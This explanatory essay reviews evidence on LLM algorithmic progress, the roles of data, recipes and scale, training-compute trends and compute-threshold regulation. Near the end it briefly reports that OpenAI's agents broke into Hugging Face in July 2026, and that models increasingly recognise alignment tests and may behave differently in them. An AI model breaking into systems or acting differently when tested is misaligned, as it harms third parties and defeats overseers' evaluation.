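Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better recipes and better datasets are mostly independent. In the grid of 49 combinations, adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, the joint gain in the third row of the table is only a third of what two independent multipliers would produce. The remaining 12% of the variation may be enough to explain this gap, since a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

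Because the gains from data and the recipes overlap, data's share depends on which gets full credit. Crediting data with its full 12-fold gain leaves only about 1.25-fold for the recipes, while crediting the recipes with their full 3.7-fold gain leaves about 4-fold for data. Data's share of the joint gain is therefore between 52% and 92% on a logarithmic scale. Data contributes more under either way of counting, but its lead may be smaller than 12.0 and 3.7 suggest.

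### What the experiment leaves out

The largest compute budget, 10^19 FLOP, is about 50 million times smaller than that of the largest known training run. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with roughly 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so even the oldest dataset was big enough. With a hundred times the compute and the same ratio, a model would need to go through OpenWebText more than six times. The experiment therefore measures the quality of the newer datasets but not the advantage of their much larger size.

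Small models may also benefit more than large ones from clean text, because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. The advantage of strict filters tends to fade as compute grows, though some gains seem to persist at larger budgets. When the DCLM project compared datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the project claimed a tenfold gain for its own filtered dataset.

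The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText on ten sets of easy questions in ordinary English, which barely test knowledge of patent law or the ability to program. The Pile could beat OpenWebText on a programming test, and recent filters that favour educational text would probably look less impressive there.

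These results probably understate how much model recipes contributed. Several of the changes since 2019 keep training stable in very large models or reduce the computation needed for long texts, which doesn't help a model this small. Patel and Han think the main contribution of this work was to make larger training runs possible. They also did only limited tuning of each recipe's training settings, so the 3.7 figure is less certain than its error bars imply.

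The experiment did not test synthetic text, expert-written data or post-training, which Millidge's case largely rests on. It therefore supports only the narrower claim that better selection of web pages has done more for small pretrained models than better recipes have.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) informally compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs about $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The paper suggests that this drop could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The figure for data is a guess chosen to make the four factors multiply to 600, so it shows only that data could plausibly have contributed that much.

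A reply to that essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021, with the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023. Gopher reaches the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, with about a tenth of the compute. The Gopher paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain this. Data is a plausible explanation, because DeepMind used its own filtered collection while the other two families trained on the Pile. Nobody has tested this by swapping the datasets.

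### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They changed the model and kept the training data the same throughout. First they replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer, one at a time, with older versions. Most replacements raised the compute needed to reach a given loss by less than a factor of two.

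The effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together gave a predicted 3.6-fold improvement in efficiency for a modern transformer over one built from the older parts, but the measured improvement was only 1.3-fold. Including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates for changes that couldn't be tested, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

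The missing gain appeared in experiments with models of different sizes. As compute C increased, the transformers' reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTMs' as C^−0.067, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's efficiency advantage. Old and modern transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

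| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes |
| 2020 scaling advice to the Chinchilla ratio | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The first two rows make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and afterwards only kept buying chips would therefore seem to make steady "algorithmic progress" relative to LSTMs, but none relative to an ordinary transformer.

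The total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTMs were smaller. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the line still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

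The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat its gain as a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two estimates in which the gain rises with compute. The two disagree on its size, since one is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other is 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP.

The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that the researchers set out to explain. Better data could account for the difference, but errors in the exponents or many small untested improvements could account for it just as well. Fogelson has said that the team does not claim that better data is the cause.

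### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies hardly overlap, which is why one can credit data with most of the progress while the other credits two changes in how developers build and scale models. Patel and Han start in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so their period excludes the switch to transformers, the largest gain in the other study. They also gave every recipe its best split between parameters and tokens, which removes the second-largest gain. Gundlach and colleagues kept the data fixed and measured loss instead of test scores. Where the two studies can be compared, they agree that refinements to the transformer have brought modest gains in small models.

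Combining their results gives a rough estimate for larger models. At about 10^22 FLOP, the gains from the Chinchilla ratio (3.7), mixture-of-experts (2) and the refinements to the transformer (1.3) multiply to about 10. If data kept its multiplier of 12 at that scale, it would account for about half of the gain since 2019. If its multiplier shrank to 3 and mixture-of-experts had a multiplier of 7, data's share would be about a quarter. This estimate mixes gains measured by loss with gains measured by benchmark scores, and it multiplies gains that probably overlap. It also leaves out synthetic text and post-training, which could raise data's share again. Still, it suggests that the 52 to 92% from the small experiment shouldn't be applied to large models.

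A direct test would repeat the four corners of Patel and Han's grid (old and new recipe, old and new data) at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. If the multiplier stayed near 12 for data and near 4 for the recipes, the finding that data contributed more would hold well beyond small models. If data's multiplier fell and the recipes' rose, data's share would be shrinking with scale. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP are also good enough to get meaningful scores on harder tests, including programming, and researchers could measure their loss on several kinds of text.

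Training five model sizes per corner at the largest budget would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second and $2 per chip-hour, that is about $280,000, which is little for a leading developer but a lot for most academic groups. The main difficulty is that the old dataset is small. A compute-optimal model at the largest budget needs about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes over OpenWebText. The researchers would have to report separately how much performance the model loses because the text is poor and how much because it is repeated.

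### How long the web can keep yielding gains

For data to keep improving training efficiency 1.51-fold a year, it would have to deliver another 12-fold gain by 2031. Most of the datasets in the experiment are different selections from the same Common Crawl pages, and the amount of text on the web grows by only a few percent a year. Once a pipeline extracts every page cleanly, removes duplicates and gives each page the best possible weight, better selection can't improve the result further.

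Nobody knows how close current datasets are to that point. Datasets clearly had not reached it in 2024, because newer methods such as Liang's generative curation have since recovered better text, and many times more usable text, from the same pages. But developers can gain only once from recovering a table that an earlier extractor deleted.

Further gains will increasingly have to come from text that isn't on the web. Developers already pay experts to write problems and solutions, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Developers can also generate synthetic text in almost any quantity, but they usually need a strong model to write it.

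Such gains look larger than they are if the stronger model's compute is not counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That makes it more than thirty times as efficient as its teacher if only its own training run is counted.

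## Do efficiency gains lower training compute or raise capability?

A developer can use an efficiency gain to train the same model with less compute, to train a better one with the same compute, or to free compute for other work, such as answering users. Better data, distillation and compression slow the growth of training compute only if developers take the first option.

The best option depends on how much extra ability is worth to the developer. Suppose a developer uses C operations of training compute, its methods have a compute multiplier of m, and the model's value depends only on the effective compute, mC. The developer should add compute until another operation would cost more than the value it adds. The table shows what the developer should do under this rule if m rises tenfold.

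| How value depends on effective compute | Best training compute after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed level has any value | A tenth as much |
| Every doubling adds the same value, in proportion to ln(mC) | Unchanged |
| Value grows in proportion to (mC)^0.2 | 1.8 times as much |

In the second row, ln(mC) = ln m + ln C, so a better method adds the same amount, ln m, at any compute budget and doesn't change the value of an additional operation.

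A company that only wants to sort customer complaints fits the first row and will keep the saving. Companies competing to build the best model probably fit the second or third, because a slightly better model can win customers from a rival.

### Training budgets at the frontier

Total compute has grown while efficiency has improved. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has risen a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is nearly fivefold a year.

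Single training runs have grown less than many people assumed. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model just under 10^26 FLOP took about five times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas fivefold growth each year would have multiplied training compute by more than a hundred over the same period.

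Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His term presumably includes better data, and he gives no breakdown.

There may be exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training budgets from public information, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have taken more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of what he had previously expected.

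Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article attributes this to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance and to OpenAI not having enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months.

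The second reason is temporary, so a smaller run in one year is weak evidence that developers have stopped wanting larger ones. You also calculates that keeping the old pace, a hundredfold increase in training compute every two years, would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, because capacity would need to grow only about fivefold a year.

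In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if existing trends continued. That is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year from now, slower than the fivefold average since 2020. A developer starting from 10^26 FLOP would need about 5.6-fold annual growth. The disclosures from Anthropic don't rule out the projection, but they show that a company can stay at the frontier for a year or more without increasing its training compute at the projected pace.

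Developers also have a technical reason to reinvest savings. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many new methods save more at larger scale, so a developer who used one to cut its budget would lose part of the benefit.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, measured on its own program code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the first model in the record, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

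In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's methods certainly improved in that time. In 2024 it launched GPT-4o with about the same loss as GPT-4, at a sixth of GPT-4's original price for input and a quarter for output. OpenAI seems to have used much of its progress in pretraining to make models cheaper to run. A chart of loss over time shows only the part of an efficiency gain that a developer uses to pretrain a better model.

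People disagree about why the line then turned down so sharply. OpenAI credits long-term research, more compute and, to a small extent, AI doing the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a similar but more detailed explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems around March 2026. In this account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the chips it had acquired in that time for several larger runs. If so, the fast decline is a delayed catch-up and should end.

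The two readings lead to different forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach 0.69, the middle of that range, in a little over five months if it fell at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, or in about three years at the old rate of 0.022 a year.

The measurements may be slightly off. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. These problems would not easily produce a fall this large among models that all came out after the token change.

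The efficiency gain behind this fall in loss is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take to cut the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 if reducible loss shrinks with effective compute as C^−0.155, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues used.

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Reducible loss before and after | Increase in effective compute |
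|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 → 0.76 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 → 0.26 | 19-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 71-fold |

The exponent comes from general text and may differ for code, so these figures only illustrate the range.

The published data don't show how much of the improvement came from better training text. A larger model, more tokens, a better design and cleaner data all lower the loss, and OpenAI hasn't released the size or training compute of each model. The loss on OpenAI's codebase would also fall if the company raised the share of program code in its training text, or chose code more like its own, even if the models got no better at predicting other text. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model recipes, but they tested models trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, and OpenAI's curve neither supports nor contradicts their finding. OpenAI could settle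 much of this by publishing the loss on several kinds of text and by training a model with an older recipe on its new data.

### How much comes after pretraining

The earlier comparison of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 showed that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to ability. Kaplan's figures, as reported by IT之家, also include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

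| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model, gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The two reasoning models gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost unchanged pretraining. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

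When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 means that o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long.

Reinforcement learning explains much but not all of the gain. Both o1 and o3 also use more compute on each question, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The returns diminish here as well. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's, and the index rose by 6.5 points.

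Progress across the industry sped up around when developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one such jump, which could simply reflect when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

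METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside, prefers another explanation for the second jump. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems doing part of the research. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed some of the supporting analysis before publication. Outsiders can't currently tell which of the two explanations is right. In either case, most of the change happened outside the pretraining budget.

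### Where the compute goes

Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training compute. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reinforcement learning run that was small compared with the pretraining of its base model. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, developers were using nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by the time of Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5. Developers can increase reinforcement learning compute quickly while it is a small part of the budget, because even a tenfold increase barely affects the total. Once it matches pretraining compute, it can only grow as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore suggests that the recent acceleration may be a one-time effect that brings progress forward by less than a year.

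Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in the previous year, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released, rather than to the final training runs of its released models.

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent gains, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true partly because researchers find better methods by training and comparing many models, and methods whose benefit depends on scale need fairly large tests. A low training compute figure for a finished model leaves out the compute used to develop its training methods.

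Generating training text takes comparatively little compute. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens, which is a fiftieth of a 10^26 FLOP budget. The amount grows if the developer throws much of the text away.

Serving users can take as much compute as training. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processed them all, it would use 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's total compute went to running models for users. Such a developer has a strong reason to use an efficiency gain to make its model smaller, since that frees chips every day the model is in use. But it can use those chips for research or the next training run, so even this saving may not lower its total compute.

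### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, first published in 2023, Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown described two simultaneous effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer can train a better model with the same budget. Large investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new abilities first, and others follow as the cost falls.

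The time between the two groups depends on the gap in compute and on how quickly it becomes irrelevant. If a follower has 1/r of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower needs

ln r / ln g

years to match what the leader can do now. With a hundredth of the compute, that takes 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6. The follower's own budget usually grows too, which shortens the wait. If its compute grows fourfold a year and the requirement falls threefold, the two rates multiply to 12, and a 16-fold gap is worth about 13 months. That happens to match IFP's estimate for Chinese labs without distillation.

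Trailing labs can also save compute by relying on experiments that leading labs have already run. ChinaTalk notes that they can adopt proven efficiency gains, train on the same reinforcement learning environments at lower cost, and pick up ideas from blog posts and former colleagues. All of these channels probably help keep the measured lag of the best open models to a few months.

Like Fogelson and colleagues, Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up where performance has a ceiling. They also point out that a follower whose model matches last year's leader may still lose to this year's, for example if one uses AI to attack computers and the other to defend them. The delay is useful to governments. The largest developers tend to discover dangerous abilities first, so their tests can give everyone else some time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. The case for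 paying special attention to the largest training runs depends heavily on this order of events.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and METR's *Notes* list New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the other rules for frontier developers.

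These laws don't all count the same compute. The introduction to the EU AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and doesn't mention synthetic data. Neither text says that the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the student's total.

The difference can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A 200-billion-parameter teacher model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, generated 5 trillion of those 15 trillion.

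| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and writing the synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

All three rows describe the same model. A developer who downloads the synthetic text instead of generating it may have no way of knowing how much compute went into it. If all of the teacher's compute counted, a tiny student of a very large model would always exceed the threshold, however weak it was. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost over $5 million in compute. That includes serious attempts to copy a frontier model and leaves out hobby projects, but DeepSeek's distilled models, and probably most others, would cost far less than $5 million.

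A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater capability as training methods improve. The table shows how the compute needed to train an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall at two rates of improvement, both within the range of published estimates.

| Years from now | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
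| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, already falls below the EU's compute threshold despite nearly matching GPT-5. The EU can still designate such a model on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

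Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the US threshold to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish says the 10^26 threshold misses capable models. He adds that it did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks the company trains more efficiently. At the rates in the table, though, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 to 25 months of progress.

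A lower threshold also covers many more developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. This keeps the regulator's work manageable, but it lets the kind of model that was dangerous in 2026 go unregulated in 2029, when many more people can afford to train one.

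The same trend is a harder problem for agreements between countries. A common plan is to monitor all the world's large computing clusters and share new algorithms openly, on the assumption that nobody can do much with those algorithms without a monitored cluster. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this assumption, since a model near the frontier may already need less compute than its designers assumed. Nesov replies that the outcome depends on which abilities are dangerous. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods of 2026 reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, in which case a copy would still need 10^26 FLOP and better models would need more.

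### The case for compute thresholds and the alternatives

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The number is easy to calculate, and a regulator can check it against data centre records. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of the finished model to decide what the developer has to do. Efficiency gains make the filter less accurate over time, but some errors are tolerable if the law has another way to reach the models the filter misses.

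Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in the same year that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable for fixed compute thresholds. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, and to abilities gained through fine-tuning or extra compute during use. She favoured thresholds that adjust automatically and combine compute with other measures of risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) extends the criticism to laws that treat pretraining scale as the bottleneck, since developers have turned to inference-time reasoning to raise capabilities.

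OpenAI proposes using loss instead. Developers would agree on a value of pretraining loss and promise not to go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Better data, a better design and a larger budget all lower the loss, so developers couldn't get around the limit by pretraining more efficiently.

A developer can get around the limit after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects that developers could manipulate the measure once it had consequences. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Distillation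 would open a similar gap between loss and capability, because a small student of a strong reasoning model can be very good at mathematics and still have the high loss of a small model.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult, but Microsoft has shown that it is possible. According to thezvi, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way. Most other companies don't, but measuring bits per byte would correct for the difference. Sharing a test set with more companies also makes it more likely that the text will end up in someone's training data.

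Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do. IT之家 reports that Kaplan's post suggests combining a capability index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. A capability index captures gains from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning, so it comes closest to measuring what regulators care about. But a company only learns the result after it has trained the model, and benchmarks become less useful over time. Epoch AI describes the scale of its index as arbitrary and may recalibrate it. Safety test results may also be unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A study that METR published in November 2026 found that recent models are increasingly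 able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the situation looks fake.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law should choose which companies to regulate by their total spending on AI research and development. A company couldn't escape such a rule by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, experiments or synthetic data, because all of these would count towards the total. But the rule would not cover a small company that cheaply distils a dangerous model from someone else's. SB 53's strictest duties already apply only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and have revenue above $500 million a year.
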